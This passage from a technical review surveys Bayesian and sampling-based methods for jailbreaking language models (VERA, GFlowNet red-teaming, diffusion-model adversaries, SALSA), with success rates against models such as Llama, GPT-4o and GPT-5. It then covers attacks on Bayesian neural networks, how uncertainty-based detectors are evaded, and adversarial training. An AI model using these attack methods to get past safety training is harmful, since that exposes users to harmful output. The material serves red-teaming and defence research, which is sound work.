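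Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible because normalising it requires summing over all prompts, and computing the likelihood requires summing over all harmful responses. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid those sums.

### Fitting an attacker to the posterior

Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, use variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. They choose a family of distributions q and adjust its parameters until q is close to the posterior. Here q is the attacker, Vicuna 7B with a small set of extra trainable weights. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior is the same as maximising

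E[log p(harmful | x) + log p(x) − log q(x)], with x ~ q

The first term rewards prompts that work, and the second rewards prompts that are plausible under the prior. The third penalises an attacker that puts too much probability on a few prompts. The prior is the attacker before training. This attacker is instructed to attack the chosen behaviour, so the prior covers attempted attacks rather than everyday text.

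A judge model's score replaces the likelihood. The victim answers each prompt once, and the judge scores the answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The attacker learns by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes high-scoring prompts more probable.

A judge's score is a classifier's confidence about one answer, not the probability that the victim model will give a harmful answer. Averaging the logarithm of the score also changes the target. If a prompt scores 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half, its average score is 0.5, but its average logarithm corresponds to a score of about 0.1. The objective therefore undervalues prompts that work only some of the time.

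The objective can also put an adjustable weight β on the KL divergence from the prior. The optimal attacker then has q(x) ∝ p(x) · J(x)^(1/β), where J is the judge's score, treated as fixed for each prompt. Bayes' rule requires β = 1. Lochab and colleagues tried four values of β and found success rates of 76.5% at 0, 90.0% at 0.4, 94.0% at 0.8 and 87.5% at 1.2. At β = 0.8, a prompt with a score of 1 is weighted 316 times as heavily, relative to the prior, as one with a score of 0.01. However, their comparison with reinforcement learning lists the reward as J, not log J. With J as the reward and the same β, a perfect prompt would be weighted at most 3.5 times as heavily as a useless one, so the attacker would stay close to its prior.

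VERA also stops training at the first success, because longer training caused the attacker to degenerate. If one of the first 32 prompts works, the attacker is never updated. This probably happens often, since in an ablation the untrained attacker succeeded on 48.5% of behaviours with the same maximum number of prompts as VERA, which succeeded on 94.0%. The distribution VERA returns therefore lies somewhere between the prior and the posterior.

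The main test used HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours. These are the shares of behaviours on which each attack succeeded:

| Victim | Released | GCG (white-box) | VERA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 32.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | 30.0% | 21.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2023 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 2023 | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| Orca 2 7B | 2023 | 46.0% | 72.0% |
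| R2D2 | 2024 | 5.5% | 63.5% |

VERA averages 50.4% on these six models and GCG 40.2%, but nearly all of that lead comes from R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist GCG. On the other five, VERA averages 47.7% and GCG 47.1%. Matching a white-box attack without access to gradients is still a good result. VERA also beat the best earlier attacks on two models from 2023, succeeding on 53.3% of behaviours against GPT-3.5 Turbo (up from 47.5%) and 48.5% against Gemini Pro (up from 38.8%).

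A prior that favors fluent text helps adversarial prompts pass filters that block improbable text. With such a filter in place, VERA's success rate on Vicuna fell from 70.0% to 58.9%, while GCG's fell from 65.5% to 21.5%.

How well adversarial prompts transfer to other models depends on which model the attack originally targeted. Prompts that VERA found against Llama 2 7B worked on Vicuna 62.8% of the time, but prompts it found against Gemini Pro never worked on either Llama 2 model. The transfer rates for the Llama 2 7B prompts match fractions of 43, the number of behaviours on which the original attack succeeded, so they seem to leave out the harder behaviours, on which it failed.

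VERA's prompts shared less wording with each other than did those of GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, two attacks that start from human-written templates. VERA also found at least 2.5 times as many successful prompts as either attack in 1,250 seconds per behaviour against Vicuna. However, it sent Vicuna more queries, and it needs a new training run for every behaviour.

Differences in wording among the prompts do not show that the attacker has found every kind of attack. If q matches the posterior on a region that holds half of its probability and ignores the rest, the KL divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69. The omission is hard to detect during training because every prompt is sampled from q, so an attack that q never produces has no effect on the updates.

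### Sampling in proportion to a reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to produce each object with probability proportional to a reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, define the reward for a prompt as

R(x) = exp(E[log c(x, y)] / β) · p(x)^(1/γ)

where c is a classifier's probability that the victim's response y is toxic, and the average is over responses. With β = γ = 1, this is the posterior again, apart from the averaged logarithm. Lowering β favours stronger attacks, just as a larger guidance scale does in image generation.

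Training minimises the squared error

(log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all prompts. If the error is zero everywhere, then q(x) = R(x)/Z. The formula applies to any prompt, whoever generated it, so the attacker can keep learning from earlier successes. That makes it less likely to lose a type of attack it has already found.

Choosing the temperatures was hard. Lee and colleagues give examples of prompts with almost equal toxicity scores whose log prior terms were about −26 and −83. An attacker that sampled prompts exactly in proportion to the reward would generate the first more than 10²⁴ times as often as the second. Much of this gap comes from length, since every extra token lowers a prompt's probability.

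They therefore added a second stage. They keep all the prompts from training that pass thresholds for toxicity and fluency, then go back to the original attacker and train it to imitate them, weighting each equally. The final attacker approximates a uniform distribution over the good prompts that the first stage happened to find, and no longer samples in proportion to the reward.

The table shows the share of 1,024 generated prompts that produced a toxic response. Each trained attacker learned against Gemma 2B, and all the victim models date from 2023 or 2024.

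| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples, no training | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% |
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

REINFORCE produced almost the same prompt every time. It worked on Gemma and Mistral but on none of the other nine victim models tested. The REINFORCE reward included a KL penalty, so in theory its optimum was also a spread-out distribution. VERA uses the same learning rule, and early stopping may protect it from the same collapse.

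Without the second stage, the GFlowNet did worse on Gemma than an untrained model that imitated examples. Most of the method's success against safety-trained victim models therefore depends on the second stage, which no longer samples from the posterior. The first stage is still necessary because it finds the prompts. Against Llama 2 7B, it found 9,021 usable prompts, while PPO (another reinforcement learning method) found none.

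Prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 7B also worked on GPT-4o, released in 2024, 65% of the time. These rates are not comparable with VERA's because Lee and colleagues count any prompt that draws a toxic response, whereas VERA has to elicit a particular harmful behaviour.

Lee and colleagues' method took about 42 hours for the first stage of training against Llama 2 7B and two hours for the second, compared with 127 hours for REINFORCE. They did not compare their method with GCG, so the time saved is relative to other ways of training an attacker.

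### Removing the estimate of Z

Z is a sum over every possible prompt, and a bad estimate disturbs every update. *Stable-GFlowNet*, by Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), avoids it by comparing two prompts at a time:

(log[q(x₁)/q(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

The normalising constant Z cancels in the pairwise loss, much as it does in Metropolis–Hastings. If two prompts have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, the attacker should generate the first four times as often, whatever the value of Z. Kwon and colleagues prove that the pairwise loss has the same optimum as the original loss. They also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise from the victim or the classifier.

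The other problem is that toxicity classifiers may assign scores of 0.2 or 0.3 to gibberish. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are meaningless. An attacker that samples strings in proportion to their scores will therefore produce almost nothing but gibberish.

Multiplying by a language model's probability solves this but brings back the preference for short, ordinary prompts. Kwon and colleagues instead set the reward to zero if a prompt's least probable tokens are too improbable, and otherwise leave it unchanged. In Bayesian terms, this is a flat prior over fluent prompts, like the flat prior over an ε-ball. They tested each choice by counting distinct successful attacks among 1,024 prompts, with similar prompts grouped together:

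| Treatment of fluency | Loss with Z | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by language-model probability | 14 | 20 |
| Cut-off on the whole prompt's probability | 65 | 78 |
| Cut-off on the least probable tokens | 67 | 108 |

Changing the prior made more difference than changing the loss. Switching to a flat prior while keeping the old loss produced over 50 more attacks, while switching to the pairwise loss and keeping the language-model prior produced only six more.

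Methods with similar success rates can find very different numbers of distinct attacks. In the main test, against Qwen2.5 1.5B (2024), the full method found 134 distinct attacks with a success rate of 92.6%, the earlier GFlowNet found about 18 at 93.8%, and PPO found three at 91.7%.

The advantage was smaller on new victim models. Against gpt-oss-20B, released in August 2025, Stable-GFlowNet produced 90 distinct attacks, compared with 78 from an untrained model imitating examples. Their success rates were about 51% and 9%, respectively. (Kwon and colleagues print these as 0.51 and 0.09 in a column of percentages, but they appear to be fractions, since 0.51% of 1,024 prompts would be only five successes.) Against Llama 3.2 3B, the earlier GFlowNet had a higher average success rate than Stable-GFlowNet, 32% compared with 15%, although both varied widely between runs.

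### Filling in the prompt for a given response

An ordinary language model writes from left to right and gives the probability of a response after a prompt. A diffusion language model starts from a masked sequence and fills in the tokens over several steps, in any order. It represents the prompt and response jointly, so it can also work backwards from a chosen response y*:

p(x | y*) = p(x, y*) / p(y*)

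In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke and colleagues (2025) hold y* fixed and let an existing diffusion model fill in the prompt. Neither the training nor the sampling involves the victim. The posterior describes which prompts go with y* in the diffusion model's training text, so the attack relies on the victim having learned similar associations.

The samples are also approximate. In the main experiments, the model always fills a position with its most probable token, and the variety comes from hiding a random part of the response at each step. Lüdke and colleagues tried a version that chooses among candidate prompts according to the probability that the victim would respond with y*. With the same amount of compute, it did no better than drawing more prompts without using the victim.

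If each prompt independently has a probability α of working, the chance that at least one of N works is

1 − (1 − α)^N

If each prompt independently succeeds with probability α = 0.001, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5% for 100 prompts and 86% for 2,000. The attack can therefore succeed on most behaviours even if nearly all of its prompts fail.

Lüdke and colleagues also derive a lower bound on α by assuming that the diffusion model and the victim are each close to a common reference distribution. The bound is probably too loose to explain the results. If working prompts make up 1% of the reference distribution, the bound is uninformative unless the diffusion model's probability for every set of prompts is within one percentage point of the reference. Safety training also moves the victim away from ordinary text on exactly these prompts. Lüdke and colleagues reply that the reference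 could be the victim itself, but then the theory no longer explains why the diffusion model should resemble the victim.

The experimental results are much stronger. On 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, with 2,000 prompts for each, the attack broke these versions of Llama 3 8B:

| Llama 3 8B (2024) | GCG | Best-of-N | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Latent adversarial training | 20% | 6% | 98% |
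| Circuit breakers | 8% | 77% | 100% |
| MixAT | 1% | 2% | 88% |

The last three versions received extra training to resist attacks. Best-of-N randomly changes the characters of the original request, such as by scrambling the letters within words or altering capitalisation. Best-of-N also had 2,000 attempts, so it is a fairer baseline than GCG, which optimises one suffix per behaviour. The sampled prompts were the most varied in the comparison and about as fluent as ordinary requests.

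With 100 prompts per behaviour against GPT-5 (August 2025) at its minimum reasoning setting, the diffusion attack succeeded on 53% of behaviours, Best-of-N on 13% and GCG on 4%. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20B are the newest models attacked in any of the tests described here.

Lüdke and colleagues estimate that their attack needs orders of magnitude less computation than the optimisation attacks, but they count only the computation used to generate the prompts. The full benchmark also requires 200,000 responses from each victim model, which could cost more than the attack itself if obtained through a paid interface.

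The quality of the prior depends on the text the model was trained on. Two diffusion models trained on about a ninth and a thirty-fourth as much text were less successful against the hardened victims, though one was also trained differently. Versions tuned to follow instructions worked poorly, apparently because the tuning damaged their ability to infer a prompt from a response.

Filtering the training text could make the prior unreliable for the prompts the attacker needs. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 prompts that lead to a certain harmful response, 900 blunt and 100 disguised. A filter that removes 99% of the blunt prompts and half of the disguised ones leaves 9 and 50. The disguised share rises from 10% to 85%, which might help the attacker, but the model now has only 59 examples to learn from. The posterior given by Bayes' rule is then a ratio of two small probabilities, both poorly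 estimated because there are so few examples.

### A posterior over known attacks

*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) also uses variational inference. It takes 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found against three models and trains a variational autoencoder on them, a pair of networks that compress each suffix s into a code z and reconstruct s from z. But its posterior p(z | s) is a distribution over the codes that could have produced a known suffix, and it contains no likelihood for a harmful response. The attack generates new suffixes by decoding samples from the prior over codes, a standard Gaussian, rather than from this posterior.

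SALSA generated 100 suffixes in 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus, a larger generator of the same kind, and 367 seconds for a GCG attack. These times exclude the GCG runs that produced the training suffixes. With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 2 13B and 45% against GPT-4o, where AmpleGCG-Plus reached 22%.

A single suffix worked on only 5% of requests to Llama 2 13B. If draws were independent and equally likely to work on every request, at least one of 25 suffixes would work on 72% of requests, and at least one of 100 on 99%. Rajput and Subramanyam measured 73% and 96%, so the suffixes seldom all fail on the same request. This is good evidence that the suffixes vary in a useful way, though only within the kind of attack that GCG finds.

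Their theoretical argument is weaker. They show that the average success rate of generated suffixes differs from that of the training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. But new suffixes have zero probability under the training distribution, so this distance is at least the share of generated suffixes that are new. If the generator never repeats a training suffix, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any success rate from 0 to 100%.

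## Are Bayesian neural networks harder to attack?

In the attacks so far, only the attacker used a posterior. A Bayesian neural network is a victim with a posterior of its own, p(w | D), over its weights. To classify an input, it draws S weight settings and averages their predictions:

p̄(y | x) = (1/S) · Σᵢ p(y | x, wᵢ)

Most Bayesian neural networks only approximate the posterior. Mean-field variational inference fits a separate Gaussian to each weight, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at every prediction. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), applied here to weights instead of images, is the most accurate method but too slow for large networks.

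### Which gradient to follow

An attacker who computes the gradient from one draw of the weights mostly learns about that draw. Suppose each network's gradient has a part common to all of them and a private part three times as long, and all these parts are perpendicular. A single network's gradient then has a cosine of 0.32 with the common part. Averaging ten gradients raises the cosine to 0.73, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.96. The victim draws new weights for its next prediction, so moving along one network's private part has little effect on that prediction.

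It also matters what the attacker averages. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, recommend maximising the loss of the average prediction, −log p̄(y | x), instead of the average of the separate losses. If pᵢ is the probability that network i gives to the correct label and Lᵢ = −log pᵢ, the gradient is

∇(−log p̄) = Σᵢ (pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ) · ∇Lᵢ

Networks that the attack has already fooled have a small pᵢ, so they have little influence on an attack on the average prediction, but they can dominate an attack on the average loss, as in transfer attacks. Suppose there are two labels, and three networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. The average is 0.60, so the attack has not yet succeeded. An attack on the average loss pushes the fooled network's scores about ten times as hard as those of either other network. An attack on the average prediction pushes the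 scores of each of the other two about 90 times as hard as the fooled network's.

### The claim of built-in robustness

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that averaging over the posterior defeats gradient attacks. Real images occupy a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all pixel values. A network with zero loss everywhere on this surface has no gradient along it, so any gradient it has is perpendicular to the surface. The training data do not constrain the network in that direction. For every network whose gradient in that direction is v, another fits the data equally well and has gradient −v. If both have the same posterior probability, the two gradients cancel in the average.

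For example, if a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the data carry no information about its weight in a linear model, so the weight's posterior equals its prior and has mean zero. Ordinary training without weight decay instead leaves the weight at its random starting value, which an attacker can exploit by brightening the pixel.

An opposite network can exist without being as probable as the original. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, solved this problem for infinitely wide networks, which behave as Gaussian processes. The posterior mean is then a weighted sum of kernel values k(x, xᵢ) between the input and the training points. For ordinary fully connected networks, the kernel depends only on dot products. If the data lie in a flat subspace and v is perpendicular to it, every term in the slope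 along v is a multiple of v · x or v · xᵢ, so the slope is zero.

The theorem assumes infinite width, an exact posterior and data on a flat manifold, and it covers only the gradient at points on that manifold. PGD usually starts at a random point off the manifold, where the gradient need not vanish. Both papers acknowledge that a small gradient doesn't protect a network either, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign.

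The experiments seemed to support the claim anyway. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, Carbone and colleagues found that an HMC-trained network classified 97.0% of MNIST images correctly after PGD. Changing each pixel by the full budget in a random direction lowered accuracy to 85.0%. They took this as evidence that the gradient had vanished, but it also meant that their PGD attack was failing, since random noise did more damage. An attacker can always use noise, so the network's true accuracy under attack was at most about 85%. Bortolussi and colleagues later reported 86.4% accuracy under PGD for an HMC-trained network and 33.4% for an ordinary one.

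### Errors in the attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the public code for these experiments and found three problems:

- The attacks averaged gradients of the separate losses instead of differentiating the loss of the average prediction.
- The networks' raw scores were so large that many gradients came out as exactly zero.
- The code applied softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, twice. With ten labels, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, which distorts the loss and weakens the attack.

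In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) had already run into vanishing gradients with networks based on Carbone and colleagues' work, and avoided them by computing the loss from the raw scores. Bortolussi and colleagues also tested an attack that estimates gradients from queries, and Bayesian networks resisted it better than ordinary ones. But estimating gradients with finite differences can fail for the same reason, since saturated outputs do not change when the input changes slightly.

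Feng and colleagues removed the second softmax and divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the adversarial examples on the unmodified networks. A 40-step PGD attack cut accuracy from 95.9% to 2.2% for HMC and from 97.4% to 0.1% for variational inference. They list these results beside Carbone and colleagues' figures, but they used a perturbation budget of 0.3, compared with Carbone and colleagues' 0.1, so the larger budget explains an unknown part of the difference.

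Another of their tests keeps the budget fixed. In 2021, Jiaru Zhang and others proposed a regularised Bayesian network and tested it with an attack that used one random draw of the weights, applied softmax a second time and had far too large a step size. At ε = 0.16, correcting the attack reduced accuracy from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD and from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM.

### Accuracy under a corrected attack

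Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four inference methods. The fourth, function-space variational inference, approximates a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. Each attack step averaged ten posterior draws, and each final prediction averaged 100. The table shows accuracy after 40 steps of PGD, for a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

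| Victim | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57% | 6.73% | Not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

Without an attack, all of these networks were at least 92% accurate. Attack budgets this large break every undefended network, so they could hide a modest advantage, but Feng and colleagues also found no significant difference at smaller budgets. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, so the result may not hold for larger networks with equally accurate posteriors.

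Testing only with FGSM, a weak attack, would have made function-space inference look more robust than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, it kept 43.9% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary network, but PGD removed nearly all of that lead.

### Can uncertainty reveal an attack?

A Bayesian network could still be useful if it became uncertain about adversarial inputs. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction p̄, −Σ p̄ log p̄, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. The defender rejects the inputs with the highest entropy.

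Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and measured accuracy on the remaining images at each rejection rate from 0% to 99%. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every adversarial image incorrectly, average accuracy is 87.5% with a perfect detector, 50% with random rejection, and 12.5% with a detector that rejects all the clean images first.

They also tested whether the networks could recognise images of the wrong kind, such as clothes shown to a digit classifier. Here the attacker altered only the clothes, to make the network more certain about them. These are the average accuracies for the MNIST networks:

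| Inference method | Adversarial digits, FGSM | Adversarial digits, PGD | Adversarial digits, PGD+ | Clothes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% | 47.16% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% | 20.01% |
| Mean-field | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% | 18.03% |
| Function-space | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% | 15.45% |

PGD+ uses 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower the entropy. But plain PGD evades most of the detectors without targeting them, probably because it keeps raising the loss after the label changes. With two labels, entropy peaks at 0.69 when the probabilities are equal and falls to 0.06 once the wrong label reaches 99%. FGSM takes one step and often stops where the entropy is still high.

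Feng and colleagues conclude that every method fails. Their figures support this for the three approximations, which do much worse than random rejection under PGD. But on MNIST, HMC remains above 50% on adversarial digits even under PGD+, so its uncertainty still has some value there. On FashionMNIST it scores 41.3%. A better posterior may make detection harder to evade, or ten draws per step may be too few to attack HMC's uncertainty well.

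They also re-examined a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, who reported that uncertainty could reveal adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. Besides applying softmax twice, the code let the network use statistics from each batch of test images, which could reveal whether the batch was clean or adversarial. It also clipped the noisy comparison images to the wrong brightness range, making them nearly identical. After they corrected these errors, the detector did no better than chance.

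### Rules for testing a Bayesian victim

Feng and colleagues derive seven rules from these errors:

1. Use the strongest suitable attack, and for a random network attack the loss of the average prediction.
2. Make sure that the attack applies softmax only once.
3. Freeze the normalisation layers during testing, but leave dropout and other random parts on.
4. Monitor the gradients for values that vanish.
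5. Increase the budget to see whether the network breaks. If it does, check for gradients that are too uninformative to guide an attack. If it does not, attack an ordinary network with weights from the posterior, or several fixed draws.
6. If PGD fails, try a standard set of stronger attacks such as AutoAttack.
7. Attack everything that the defence relies on, including its uncertainty.

Carbone and colleagues' comparison with random noise would be a useful addition, since it needs no gradient and exposes a broken attack immediately.

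### Attacking the average network

Ten posterior draws make each attack step about ten times as expensive. Däubener and colleagues avoid this by setting every weight to its posterior mean and attacking the resulting ordinary network:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y, E[w]))

On MNIST, this was about as effective as FGSM with five posterior draws, but took 88 milliseconds per batch rather than FGSM's 366, hence the paper's figure of 4.2 times less computation. On FashionMNIST, it matched FGSM with seven draws, which took about 6.5 times as long.

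The shortcut of attacking the average network works less well with more steps. When Däubener and colleagues ran PGD on that network, the adversarial examples overfitted to it and worked worse on the Bayesian one. Running PGD with a few new posterior draws at each step was generally stronger, since the draws add up over the attack.

Averaging weights also makes little sense when the posterior has several peaks. Consider a tiny network that computes a · b · x, with weights (a, b) of either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Both settings compute x, but their average is (0, 0), which makes the output and gradient zero everywhere. Däubener and colleagues used mean-field inference, which fits a single Gaussian and so suits weight averaging. Averaging could fail with HMC samples from different peaks. The averaged network also doesn't show how much the draws disagree, so it is of little use to an attacker who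 wants to change the victim's uncertainty.

### Moving the whole prediction

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents attacks that can target any part of the posterior predictive distribution p(y | x, D), the distribution of the output y after averaging over the weights. The attacks apply to regression, where y is a number, as well as to classification.

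The first attack moves an average. The attacker chooses a function g(x, y), such as the output itself or the profit it would bring, and a target value G\*. With μ(x′) for the average of g under the predictive distribution, the attacker minimises

‖μ(x′) − G\*‖², over all x′ within the budget

The gradient is 2(μ(x′) − G\*)ᵀ∇μ(x′), where

∇μ(x′) = E[∇g(x′, y) + g(x′, y) · ∇log p(y | x′, w)]

The attacker estimates this by drawing weights from the posterior and then drawing an output y for each set of weights. The second term, which REINFORCE also uses, shifts probability towards outputs with a high g. The gradient is a product of two averages, so Arce and colleagues estimate them from separate draws. Using the same draws for both would correlate their errors and bias the product.

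The second attack moves the whole distribution. The attacker chooses a desired distribution π_A(y) and minimises the KL divergence from it to the victim's prediction. The gradient is

−E[ E_w[∇p(y | x′, w)] / E_w[p(y | x′, w)] ], with y ~ π_A

If π_A puts all its probability on one wrong label, this becomes a targeted attack on the average prediction, which Feng and colleagues recommend attacking.

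The gradient estimate is biased because it divides one sample average by another. Arce and colleagues remove the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo. They write the exact gradient as a rough estimate from M₀ draws plus an infinite series of corrections, each using twice as many draws as the last. At each step they pick one term at random, usually an early one, and divide it by the probability of picking it. If that probability falls by a factor of 2^1.5 from one term to the next, an estimate needs only about 2.2M₀ draws on average.

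Arce and colleagues say that both attacks need only samples from the predictive distribution. The attacker therefore does not need a formula for the posterior, but still needs access to the model, because both estimators use the gradient of the likelihood for each draw of the weights.

### Wine ratings and unfamiliar letters

In one test, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency that uses a small Bayesian network. An L2 change of 0.5 raises the wine's expected value from 1.4 to the target of 3. In another, the attacker tries to double the predicted quality and quadruple the variance. With changes limited to 0.7, the predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 rises from almost zero to over 0.9.

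An attacker has more difficulty changing a model's predictive uncertainty when the model was trained on plenty of data. In Bayesian linear regression with known noise variance σ², the predictive variance is xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ², where Λ grows with the number of training points. The attacker can change only the first term, by changing x. With independent standard inputs and a noise variance of 1, moving x to a distance of 2 from the centre adds about 0.006 to the variance if there are 700 training points, and about 0.4 if there are ten. Strongly correlated inputs can make a model vulnerable even with a large training set, because the data then vary little in some directions.

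Arce and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier with two hidden layers of ten units each. Without an attack, its entropy was low for digits and high for images of letters. Changing both kinds of image by an L2 distance of 0.5 nearly erased the difference. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly is less than 0.02 per pixel. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters.

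Attackers with less information had mixed results. In the winery test, not knowing the network's architecture made almost no difference. An attacker with a third of the training data missed the target of 3 by 0.73, and one who knew only the seven least useful of the eleven measurements missed by 1.36, not much less than the original gap of about 1.6. In the linear regression test, an attacker with different data and a different prior failed to raise the victim's variance.

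### What an alarm based on uncertainty can catch

High entropy can help detect random noise, unfamiliar inputs and simple attacks such as FGSM. It gives little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights, because entropy is a smooth function of the same average prediction that determines the label. The attacker can follow the gradient of the entropy down to hide an adversarial input, or up to make the system reject genuine inputs.

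The alarm may be more useful against an attacker who has to guess the posterior. Feng and colleagues leave transfer attacks on Bayesian networks to future work. Arce and colleagues' regression result suggests that uncertainty can be harder to manipulate from outside than the prediction. Arce and colleagues propose that such an attacker put a prior on several candidate models and average over them, much as transfer attackers do with Bayesian surrogates. A defender who relies on the alarm would need to test it against that attack too.

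## Does training on sampled or prior-guided attacks make models more robust?

A posterior over the weights gives a network little protection by itself, so defenders mostly rely on adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over w of (1/n) · Σᵢ max L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ, w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The inner maximization finds the worst attack on each training image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights w to withstand it. Defenders usually approximate the maximization with PGD, which is slow because ten PGD steps need ten extra gradients for every weight update. In timings by Wang and colleagues, who also designed the HMCAM attack, training a large CIFAR-10 network this way took 2,602 minutes instead of 212.

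A defender can replace the inner maximum with a distribution over attacks, or use the distribution to supply starting points or training inputs for an attack that still maximises the loss. The difference matters because the average loss can be low while the maximum is high.

### An average in place of the maximum

Ding and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over their Bayesian adversary, whose density is proportional to exp(γL) inside the ε-ball:

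min over w of (1/n) · Σᵢ E[L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ, w)], with δ drawn from that density

As γ grows, this approaches the min-max problem. At low γ, it can miss rare attacks. Suppose the loss is 10 in a region that fills a billionth of the ball and 0.1 everywhere else. At γ = 1, the average loss is 0.1002, so training does almost nothing to reduce the loss in that region, although an attacker who finds it gets a loss of 10. At γ = 3, the region has over 99.9% of the probability and the average loss is close to 10.

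The adversary's distribution depends on the weights, which adds a term to the gradient:

E[∇L] + γ · Cov(L, ∇L)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose two sampled perturbations have losses of 1 and 3, and increasing one weight raises the lower loss and reduces the higher one, both at a rate of 1. The average gradient is zero, but the covariance is −1, so training increases the weight, which reduces the higher loss. The covariance term therefore restores some of the emphasis on strong attacks.

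Ding and colleagues keep a distribution over attacks but train a single set of weights. The unified framework of Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua also allows for uncertainty about the weights, as does Bayesian Boundary Correction. This defence leaves a trained classifier fixed and learns a posterior over small extra layers, using clean and adversarial inputs together. As with any Bayesian neural network, a fair test has to attack the prediction averaged over the posterior.

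### Training against particles

Sampling the adversary's distribution from scratch after every weight update would take too long. Ding and colleagues' algorithm, Abram, instead keeps a set of perturbations, called particles, and moves them while the network trains. The version for larger datasets works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images and assign one particle to each, starting from where that particle ended in the previous batch.
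2. Move every particle by ten steps of Langevin dynamics, and project it back into the ball after each step.
3. Compute the loss of each attacked image and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights using the average gradient plus γ times the covariance.

In the original version, all 128 particles attack the same image. Spreading them over a batch takes less compute, but the covariance then also reflects differences between images. The covariance gives more weight to images that are hard to classify, whether or not the attack made them hard.

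Ding and colleagues prove that an idealised, continuous-time version of Abram approaches a limiting process over a fixed period as the number of particles N grows, provided the gradients change smoothly. For inputs with d > 4 dimensions, their bound on the squared error shrinks like N^(−2/d). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so going from one particle to 128 reduces the bound by only 0.3%. Halving it would take about 10⁴⁶² times as many particles.

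The other theorem shows that the limiting process converges exponentially fast to the best weights. It requires three further assumptions:

- The loss is strongly convex in the weights, which Ding and colleagues concede is unrealistic for deep learning.
- At the surface of the ball, the loss has no slope in the outward direction.
- The weight gradient depends only slightly on the distribution of attacks, which holds if the ball is small enough.

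The assumption about the surface excludes even a linear loss, because a linear loss is still rising at the surface and so its best attack lies there. Ding and colleagues suggest extending the loss smoothly to a ball of twice the radius, but this changes the problem slightly. They verify all the assumptions for a simple problem with a squared loss.

### Abram's results

Ding and colleagues compared Abram with adversarial training that uses one FGSM step from a random start. The table shows accuracy under attack, with a budget of 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically, and the Wasserstein attack moves brightness between pixels.

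| Attack | MNIST, original Abram | MNIST, batch Abram | MNIST, FGSM training | CIFAR-10, batch Abram | CIFAR-10, FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| Auto-PGD | 78.2% | 95.9% | 98.8% | 11.2% | 43.7% |
| Wasserstein | 86.3% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 58.0% | 55.3% |
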